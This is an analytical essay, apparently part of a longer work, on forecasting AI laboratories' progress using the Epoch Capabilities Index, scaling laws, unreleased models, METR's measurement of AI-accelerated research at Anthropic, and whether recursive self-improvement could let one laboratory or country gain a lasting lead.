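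## What the records of AI laboratories show

Since 2023 the leading companies have released new models every few months, and outsiders can test them. These tests are better evidence about single teams than the field's long run of failures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the models on one scale, so a forecaster can fit a separate trend line for each laboratory and check how well it would have predicted the next model.

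### One scale for many tests

Any single benchmark is useful only for a while. If every model fails it, or every model passes it, the results can't rank them. Epoch therefore estimates two things together, the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark. In its basic form, the method assumes that a model with ability C scores

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply scores rise with ability. On a benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, a model at 150 would score 50%, one at 155 would score 73%, and one at 175 would score 99%. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

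Epoch's scores are in arbitrary units. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, explains that Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

The scores also have wide error margins. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5 in Epoch AI's September data, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The frontier gains about 14 points a year, so that interval covers five or six months of progress. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7. That gap equals about three weeks of progress, which is too small to be sure that Fable 5 was the better model.

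Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which changes old scores. GPT-4 scored 126 in the September data and 122 in the version Globaia was using in November. Meta's Muse Spark scores 152.6 in the September data and 155.1 on another Epoch AI page. A shift of 2.5 points equals about two months of progress, so refitting alone can make a laboratory appear to gain or lose that much time.

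### Who led, and for how long

GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, until the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

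Those leads are for individual models, but a laboratory can keep the lead by replacing its own model. Epoch's September table contains 17 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5. In eight of the 17 cases OpenAI beat its own record, and in the other nine the lead moved to a different company. Between the releases of those two Claude models, OpenAI had the highest-scoring public model on 668 of 831 days, about 80%. Its longest unbroken lead lasted seven months, from the release of o3 in April 2025 to that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. The median unbroken lead for a laboratory was about 11 weeks.

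An outsider who bet on OpenAI every day would therefore have done well, much like someone who bet on Deep Thought's makers in 1989. But the margins were often tiny. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by 0.3 points, though each model's score was uncertain by several points. During OpenAI's seven-month run, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record, so a slightly different choice of benchmarks could have ended that run in July.

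Another measure of how long a lead lasts is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. The two numbers look inconsistent, since the frontier normally takes about seven months to gain 8 points.

The likely reason is that the record score rises in jumps. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 150.9 in April 2026, 7.7 points behind the leader. The record had jumped from 150.3 to 153.1 the previous November, so the first closed model to beat GLM-5.1's score was less than five months old.

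The lag also depends on the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for work such as finding security flaws in software, in a study listed in its *Leading AI companies*. A laboratory could keep a useful lead in one dangerous skill after the public had caught up with its general ability.

### Four laboratories and their trends

In December 2025, a forecaster could have predicted OpenAI's progress by drawing a line through two of its record-setting models. o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 almost exactly a year later, a rise of 12.6 points a year. The line reaches 164.3 on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Epoch scored Astra at 167, so the forecast was 2.7 points too low, equal to a little over two months of progress at that rate.

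The forecaster could have used the frontier's pace instead of OpenAI's own. The frontier rose about 15 points a year in the data up to December 2025, which gives a forecast of 166.0, only one point too low.

This single case proves little, because the two forecasts differ by 1.7 points and some models' scores change by more than that when Epoch refits the index. The table shows the same comparison for three more laboratories. The frontier forecast is each laboratory's latest score plus 15 points a year.

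| Laboratory | Line drawn through | Forecast from its own line | Forecast from the frontier's pace | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 164.3 | 166.0 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 162.8 | 164.1 | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 170.4 | 168.9 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
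| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) and Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 138.8 | 148.1 | 152.6 (Muse Spark, April 2026) |

Forecasts based on the laboratory's own trend line were closer for Google and Anthropic, while those based on the frontier's pace were closer for OpenAI and Meta. The average error was 6.4 points (about five and a half months) using the laboratories' own trend lines and 4.4 points (about four months) using the frontier's pace. Four hand-picked cases can't establish which method is better. Anthropic's result is the least certain, because Globaia's figure of 174 comes from a later version of the index than the September version used for the forecast.

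The forecast for Google was too high because the company released smaller, cheaper models between March and mid-August 2026 and no new one in its top Pro line. An outsider can't tell from the scores whether Google's research had slowed or the company was holding back a model.

The forecast for Meta was by far the worst. Its Llama models had been gaining only 5.8 points a year, and at that rate Meta would have reached Muse Spark's score nearly two and a half years later than it did. A longer trend line, starting from Meta's first LLaMA model in February 2023, is still more than 8 points too low.

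Between the two models, Meta spent about $14 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory, and recruited researchers from its rivals. All of this was in the news, but nobody had a way to estimate how many points it would add to Meta's score. The new pace didn't last either. It would have put Meta at about 159 by August 2026, but Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2.

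Meta's leap is an example of one team suddenly speeding up, but Muse Spark was still 6 points behind the leader, so it did not advance the frontier. The leap is weak evidence for a local takeoff, because a laboratory that is behind can hire people who already know how to do better, while the leader has nobody to copy.

The frontier is easier to forecast than a single laboratory, partly because it is set by whichever laboratory is ahead. If each of five laboratories independently had a 30% chance of stalling for six months, all five would stall at the same time only about one time in 400. While Google was releasing its small models, OpenAI and Anthropic kept setting records. Using data up to the start of September, Epoch AI predicted that a new record on 3 September would score 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score was well inside that interval. For 12 November, the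 prediction was 168.0 and the interval's upper limit was 174.05, which Fable 5.2 only just stayed within. Even these intervals are wide, since the one for September covers more than seven months of progress.

The frontier's trend can break too. Before OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the record was rising by about 6 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached only 145 by September 2026, 22 points below Astra. Analysts still disagree about when the trend broke. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. OpenAI's researchers were already working on those models while outsiders were still forecasting from the old trend.

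### What a laboratory can predict about itself

Insiders can run small experiments before they build a large model. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their loss measures how badly they do it. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters (the numbers a model adjusts while it learns) and training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this relationship, known as a scaling law:

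L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used in training. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which takes about a hundred times the computing power, it predicts 1.81. A laboratory can estimate the formula's constants from small models and then calculate a large model's expected loss before paying to train it.

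In its technical report of March 2023, OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the forecast shortly after training began, and the forecast was accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But it acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one test of judgment, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

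A laboratory can predict a model's loss accurately and still be wrong about what the model can do. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes the task 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. A laboratory that expected 98% per step and got 99% would have been off by only one percentage point on the steps, but it would have predicted a success rate of 36% for the task instead of 61%.

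Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason, which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. A forecaster has to predict the probability a model will give each wrong answer, as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% will pick it if the three wrong answers have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them has 35%.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that, as loss fell, performance on tasks followed a simple trend in only 39% of the cases they examined. Small changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure loss, could change the trend completely.

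Insiders can therefore forecast better than outsiders, but mostly when the next model is made in a familiar way. OpenAI had to build some reasoning models to learn how good they would be, because it could not have predicted this from a scaling law fitted to ordinary language models in 2023.

### What the public record leaves out

The best evidence about hidden progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Three of the models it learned about were unreleased, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. One had finished training in July, another between August and September, and the third between September and October.

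Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI before October 2025, and about 29 points a year since. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 a few weeks earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the new unreleased models.

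The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one big jump in the spring of 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace could still explain the public models alone. He thinks this explanation fails when the internal models are included.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 times when METR adds other laboratories' models to the data. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has partly been catching up, as Meta did. METR also warned that the index could exaggerate the improvement in messier work, because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

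A little notation shows how delays distort the public record. Suppose a laboratory's private ability is C(t) and the public sees each model after a delay of d. Public ability is then C(t − d), and the public pace of progress is

private pace × (1 − rate at which d is growing).

If the release delay stays at four months, outsiders see the true pace four months late. If the delay grows by half a month every month, a laboratory improving by 29 points a year appears to improve by 14.5, which is the frontier's usual rate, so outsiders would notice nothing unusual. If the laboratory later releases its backlog and the delay shrinks by half a month every month, an ordinary private pace of 15 points a year looks like 22.5. Unreleased models can therefore make public progress look smoother than private progress for a while and more sudden afterwards.

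Delays between announcement and release can also change which laboratory appears to lead. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, after Google had led for 16 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If o3 is counted from its announcement, Google never led that spring, and OpenAI stayed ahead for 14 months, longer than GPT-4's year in the lead. The comparison is rough because the released o3 differed from the announced version, and Google may also have had better models that it hadn't made public.

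At 29 points a year, three months of unreleased work adds about 7 points. Fable 5 took the public lead by less than one point, so the public ranking in the summer of 2026 was a poor guide to which company had the best model, counting unreleased models.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks for safety reasons, and in September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. At the frontier's usual pace, a two-week pause means about half a point less progress, far too little to see in the index. Shelving a finished model affects the public record much more, even though it may not change what the laboratory can do.

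Outsiders can sometimes see other effects of an unreleased model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws by itself, and selected partners used it before the public could. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws that June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. An outsider could have inferred from this that somebody had a powerful new tool for finding flaws, but not how good it was at anything else.

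Outsiders can also track spending. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI spent twice as much as Anthropic and both rates continued, Anthropic would catch up in about two and a half years. Such figures help show which laboratories can compete at all. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, so a forecaster watching the spending would have missed it.

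Laboratories also control what their inspectors can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His reason is a fair one, but without that evidence outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

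Anthropic's public and private accounts had already differed in August. In its public risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. After reading both, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

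Full access still left uncertainty. METR describes much of the non-public evidence as open to several interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. If the people running a laboratory can't say exactly how fast it is progressing, outsiders who forecast from its public releases should allow for large errors.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a blogger read about 700 pages of Hanson and Yudkowsky's arguments and scored the side predictions that could be checked against events. For each one, he asked whose view made the outcome more surprising. He concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though weighting the topics differently could make it a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

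The blogger sided with Yudkowsky on Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense that Hanson had thought promising, and on AI arriving before brain emulation. The blogger sided with Hanson on hardware, because Yudkowsky had thought a home computer of 2008 could run a human-level mind, while the successful systems needed enormous computing power. Hanson was also favored on the two predictions most relevant to a local takeoff. He had expected AI designs to converge, which would let developers share their methods and what their systems had learned, while Yudkowsky had expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them.

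Several readers disputed the verdict on sharing. They agreed that developers copy one another's methods, but said developers mostly train each new system from scratch. Averaging the parameters of two networks can combine what they have learned, but generally only if both started from the same partly trained model. There is no easy way to transfer a fact directly from one language model to another that hasn't learned it. These readers were right to separate methods from learned knowledge, because a rival can adopt a published method within months but can't extract everything a closed model has learned.

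Others thought the blogger had been too generous to Hanson. Hanson admired Cyc because he expected AI to need a great deal of knowledge collected and organised by hand, but networks trained on raw text did without it. One reader argued that scientists in 2008 could have got a long way with the computers they already had if they had been given today's research papers, which would mean that ideas matter more than Hanson's winning the argument about hardware suggests.

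The blogger found it hard to say who was right about lumpiness. Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A critic thought the improvement came mostly from more computing power, plus the engineering to use it and perhaps one or two ideas. Neither the blogger nor the critic could check, because OpenAI hadn't published how it built GPT-4.

A later reviewer was harsher, concluding that if people still argue about who was right after the facts are in, the predictions may have been too vague to score. The tally is also so small that a narrow win for Hanson is little evidence that his method was better. Two equally good forecasters who disagreed on six independent questions would split them evenly only 31% of the time, so one of them would usually come out ahead by chance.

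### Small teams

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with billions of dollars and hundreds or thousands of staff. A small team that depends on a few ideas should be much less predictable, so forecasts of its progress would probably have larger errors than the 3 to 14 points in the four worked examples.

The closest thing to a newcomer in Epoch's table is Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025. The better of its two models from July 2026 scored 150.2, about 12 points below the leader and at a level the frontier had passed nine months earlier. A new team can evidently get within a year of the frontier quickly, but this one had raised about $2 billion.

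No laboratory in the table jumped years ahead of everyone else. The largest increase in the record up to September 2026 was 6.6 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, which put the record about ten months ahead of its earlier trend. GPT-4 may have been a larger jump, but the table starts in 2023, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The table's 17 records include no jump of more than a year, but the true rate of such jumps could be as high as 16% per record, using the usual 95% confidence level.

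The scaling law is the main obstacle for a small team that builds language models in the usual way. A team with a hundredth of a large laboratory's computing power would need an idea that makes training a hundred times more efficient to match the laboratory's loss. It could instead start from an open-weight model and be about four months behind, but every rival could start from the same model.

The table offers almost no evidence about a team with a completely different algorithm, like the one Byrnes expects. Epoch can score only models that somebody lets it test. Until such a team released something, nobody could tell from the index whether it had spent the past year making rapid gains or achieving nothing.

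## Whether AI that does AI research would let one laboratory pull away

From the first transatlantic cable to GPT-4, people did most of the research, at the speed people think. Better tools, such as wind tunnels, helped them but did not design their own successors. If an AI laboratory's models take over the work of building the next models, each new model makes the laboratory better at building the one after it. Yudkowsky's rule was that a trend is no guide once its causes have changed, and it is hard to think of a bigger change in the causes of research than this one.

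Hanson's UberTool was also meant to outgrow everyone by using tools to improve tools, but people have now started to measure how strong this feedback is in AI. Even strong feedback could speed up every laboratory equally, so a forecaster also needs to know whether the gains would stay with the team that made them.

### When the feedback sustains itself

Let A be a laboratory's software efficiency, so that doubling A lets it reach the same ability with half the computing power, and let R be its research effort. In a standard economic model, efficiency grows at the rate

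dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β),

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, each doubling of effort brings

r = λ / β

doublings of efficiency.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. If r is more than 1, the extra researchers produce more than one further doubling, and progress keeps speeding up. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows.

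The speed-up might fade slowly. If the first doubling takes six months and β is 0.5, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) would take 3.7 years with r at 1.2 and seven years with r at 0.8. Both would look like very fast progress, and an outsider might need years of data to tell them apart.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition for the present, while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the ECI, and the feedback sustains itself if

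r × s × 6.5 > 1,

where s is the proportion by which research effort rises for each extra ECI point. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its developer uses about 2.7 times as much training compute. They assume that better software helps as much as more computing power does.

They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. With r at that value, s has to exceed 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

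Nobody has measured s directly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated it from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit, so each point would have raised productivity by about 9%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

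Their inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. The estimates they list for software progress at the frontier range from 2.5 to 10 times a year, and in another survey technical workers estimated their own gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. This table gives r × s × 6.5 for several combinations, with growth in research inputs fixed at three times a year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | AI makes researchers 1.4 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
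|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the highest values of both numbers exceeds 1. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the lowest figures in the table. But two of Cunningham's co-authors wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

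Research inputs may also be growing faster than they used to. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs now grow much faster than threefold a year and software progress hasn't kept up, r is below 1.

Feedback can also start strongly and then run out. Suppose training uses two programs that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that program ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55%, but no further improvement to it can cut the total below half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the apples it can reach, so its first harvest is a poor guide to its second.

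The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, because each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to advance in AI research as it has in mathematics, where it went from failing to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving, by his account, a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises both arguments. Patel's comparison is weakened by the fact that checking a proof takes little computation, while testing an idea for training a large model can take a great many chips.

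### The same lag, a larger gap

Suppose a follower is three months behind, and both laboratories gain 14 ECI points a year, the frontier's recent pace. The follower trails by 3.5 points. If both then move four times faster, it is still three months behind, but it trails by 14 points. When both move at the same steady pace,

gap in points = pace × lag in time.

Using AI to speed up AI research doesn't by itself lengthen a follower's lag. If the follower goes through the same stages as the leader three months later, including the stage when AI takes over the research, it stays three months behind however fast progress becomes. It falls further behind only if something makes it progress more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. If the follower started three months behind and moved at twice the old pace while the leader moved at four times the old pace, it would be 17.5 points behind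 after six months. It would then need another seven and a half months to reach the level the leader had reached by that point.

A constant lag can still be dangerous. Fourteen points is a year of progress at the current pace, so the leader would have AI that would take its rivals a year to match at that pace. In a paper from autumn 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others warned that a small lead could become a decisive advantage for one company or country. They thought even the prospect could cause an international conflict, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

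A laboratory with a three-month lead might have time to find flaws in a rival's software, but it wouldn't have time to build a large data centre or a chip factory. It would therefore have trouble turning a short software lead into a lasting hardware lead unless it already controlled the hardware.

### What people measured in 2026

Anthropic uses its own models to rate how much Claude contributes to its AI research. By its figures, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising only the general direction. (InfoCom gives the earlier figure as 1% in March.) Naam points out that Anthropic's graph of these figures shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but no cases of it completing research entirely on its own.

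If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger, but we can't tell how much larger from the share of work it leads.

METR's researchers guessed in a November assessment that AI caused about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace. The total speed-up was 1.9 times, so by that guess AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled its pace could therefore be true even though the total pace had nearly doubled. But METR said that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

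The 1.9 figure could easily be wrong. METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how its researchers analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi complains.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a 2025 forecasting study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. A doubling at one laboratory doesn't meet that threshold, but it makes the superforecasters'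 estimate look low.

Anthropic's staff reported much bigger gains than METR measured. In informal polls and interviews, people using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Such answers are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked faster.

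If the 12 is roughly right, something else must be holding research back, since the laboratory as a whole sped up far less. Researchers might be writing code very quickly and then waiting for chips to run their experiments.

OpenAI's figures look less impressive as Naam reads them. He used the company's records of how often its models finished research tasks without human help. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could finish 80% of the time took a person about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than earlier in the year. On METR's benchmark, the equivalent length was three hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and extrapolating from the ECI gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Real research was evidently much harder for the models than the benchmark tasks.

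Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that newer data showed some growth between June and October, but much less than forecasts had implied. His choice of an 80% success rate affects how slow that growth looks. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled to 46% by October, but none of that improvement counts towards an 80% standard. People who want to leave a model alone for weeks need the stricter measure, but a 46% success rate is very useful to a researcher who can quickly check the result and try again.

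Spending on AI assistance has risen even faster than success rates. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth paying for, but not how much they speed up its research.

METR also ran a small direct test. Volunteers had made 82 improvements that together made the training of a small language model 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500. It then gave six AI models the improved version and up to $10,000 to spend, and The Decoder reported that they made only small contributions. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%, so the test was unlikely to produce a large one.

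### Secrets, staff and chips

Hanson's best argument against Yudkowsky's basement scenario was that secrets leak when employees change jobs. An AI workforce would weaken that argument. Copies of a model don't go to conferences, and a rival couldn't hire them away with signing bonuses like the $100 million ones Meta reportedly offered. Davidson, interviewed in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the double digits. If a laboratory could run a million AI researchers of that quality, a rival that hired away a few of its human employees would get a much smaller share of the laboratory's knowledge.

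Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. People would still choose the main directions for a while, so they would know the most valuable secrets and could take them elsewhere. Theft would also become more serious, because someone who copied the model's parameters and had the chips to run it would have the laboratory's whole AI research staff, whereas a departing employee takes only what she remembers.

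Chips may be harder to copy than ideas. A laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments than a rival with the same software. Some improvements also work well only at large scale, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss. A small rival might therefore gain little from learning exactly how the leader trains its models.

However, the leader also sells its models, so a follower can buy access to the latest public one and be behind only by the time the leader waited before releasing it. That delay matters more when progress is faster. If we take the 9% per point at face value, a three-month delay at 14 points a year makes the leader's researchers about 1.35 times as productive as those of a follower using the public model. At 56 points a year, the same delay makes them 3.4 times as productive.

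A leading laboratory would therefore have a stronger reason to keep its best model private as progress sped up. But it would lose sales, and it needs the money to pay for chips. It could instead release a weaker version, which would keep some of the revenue and still deny rivals its best model.

Training methods spread between laboratories even when the models themselves do not. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model and published the method. Anthropic's redactions are evidence both for and against one laboratory pulling away. They kept the details from the public, but if those details could help others go faster, as the company fears, a rival who learned them could use them.

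The labs behind the leader are automating their research too. According to *2027*, a piece in the newsletter The Random Archivist, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement), and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was already speeding up training. Executives have an obvious reason to tell investors this. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all get a similar boost at about the same time, none of them has to fall further behind.

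The leading models were close together in March. Stanford HAI (2026) reported ratings from a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's, at 1,424, about 61% of the time. The ratings cover only models the public can use, and they reflect how well a model answers ordinary questions more than its skill at AI research.

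### When a lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of RAND (2026), models when an early lead in strong AI would turn into permanent dominance. The model tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a following one in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have and, in some versions, how much capital they have.

A version with just one gap, G, shows the logic. Suppose the leader's advantages add a fraction a of the gap each year, and copying and catching up remove a fraction b. Then

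dG/dt = (a − b) × G.

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.7, the gap halves about every three and a half years. If the values are swapped, it doubles in the same time. A lead of any size can therefore disappear if b is bigger than a, or grow without limit if a is bigger.

Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of combinations of assumptions, because nobody knows the right values. He varied how quickly investment responds and whether a shortage of hardware limits the use of AI. Some combinations led to convergence and others let a modest early lead grow into extreme dominance, so he doesn't treat either outcome as inevitable.

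In his model, rapid self-improvement was enough to make a lead permanent, but it wasn't necessary. A leader could also pull away because wider use of its AI gave it more to learn from, or because its profits paid for more hardware. A follower could delay or prevent dominance gained in either of these ways, especially by acting while the gap was still small. Once an intelligence explosion was under way, the follower's efforts generally did little.

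Sytsma's results apply less directly to two companies in California than to two rival powers. Companies in the same country buy chips from the same suppliers and hire from the same universities, which makes catching up easier. Investors also fund most of AI laboratories' spending, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so a follower can buy chips before it has a leader's revenue. But a leader that grew fast enough could buy up chips its rivals needed. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and work reliably, and he leaves out loss of control, so his simulations can't show how likely permanent dominance is in practice.

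### What would break the reference class

The past would clearly no longer be a good guide if the second laboratory kept falling more months behind the leader despite having similar money and chips. Since early 2024, no laboratory has had the best public model for more than about seven months in a row. If one stayed ahead for two years and its rivals took longer to match each new model, the forces that used to close gaps between laboratories would evidently have weakened. A growing gap in points wouldn't be enough to show this, because faster progress widens that gap even when the second laboratory stays the same number of months behind.

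Progress that kept accelerating without more people or chips would be evidence of the feedback. Laboratories keep adding both, so the public record can't provide that evidence. A laboratory could get closer by randomly assigning research teams its newest model or the previous one and comparing how much they achieved with the same computing budget. A gain of more than 15% per ECI point would pass Cunningham and colleagues' test. It would not show that the gains stayed within one laboratory, so the lag between laboratories would still need to be tracked.

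Other popular figures would do little to settle whether one laboratory is pulling away. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and the share of work that Claude leads could reach 90% without any change in which laboratory is ahead.

Hinton, Pachocki, Clark and their co-authors want to place inspectors inside the leading companies and make those companies report how much of their research is automated and how fast they are progressing. Inspectors at a single company could measure its acceleration, as METR did at Anthropic. To tell whether that company was pulling away, they would also have to test its rivals' unreleased models on the same scale and at about the same time.
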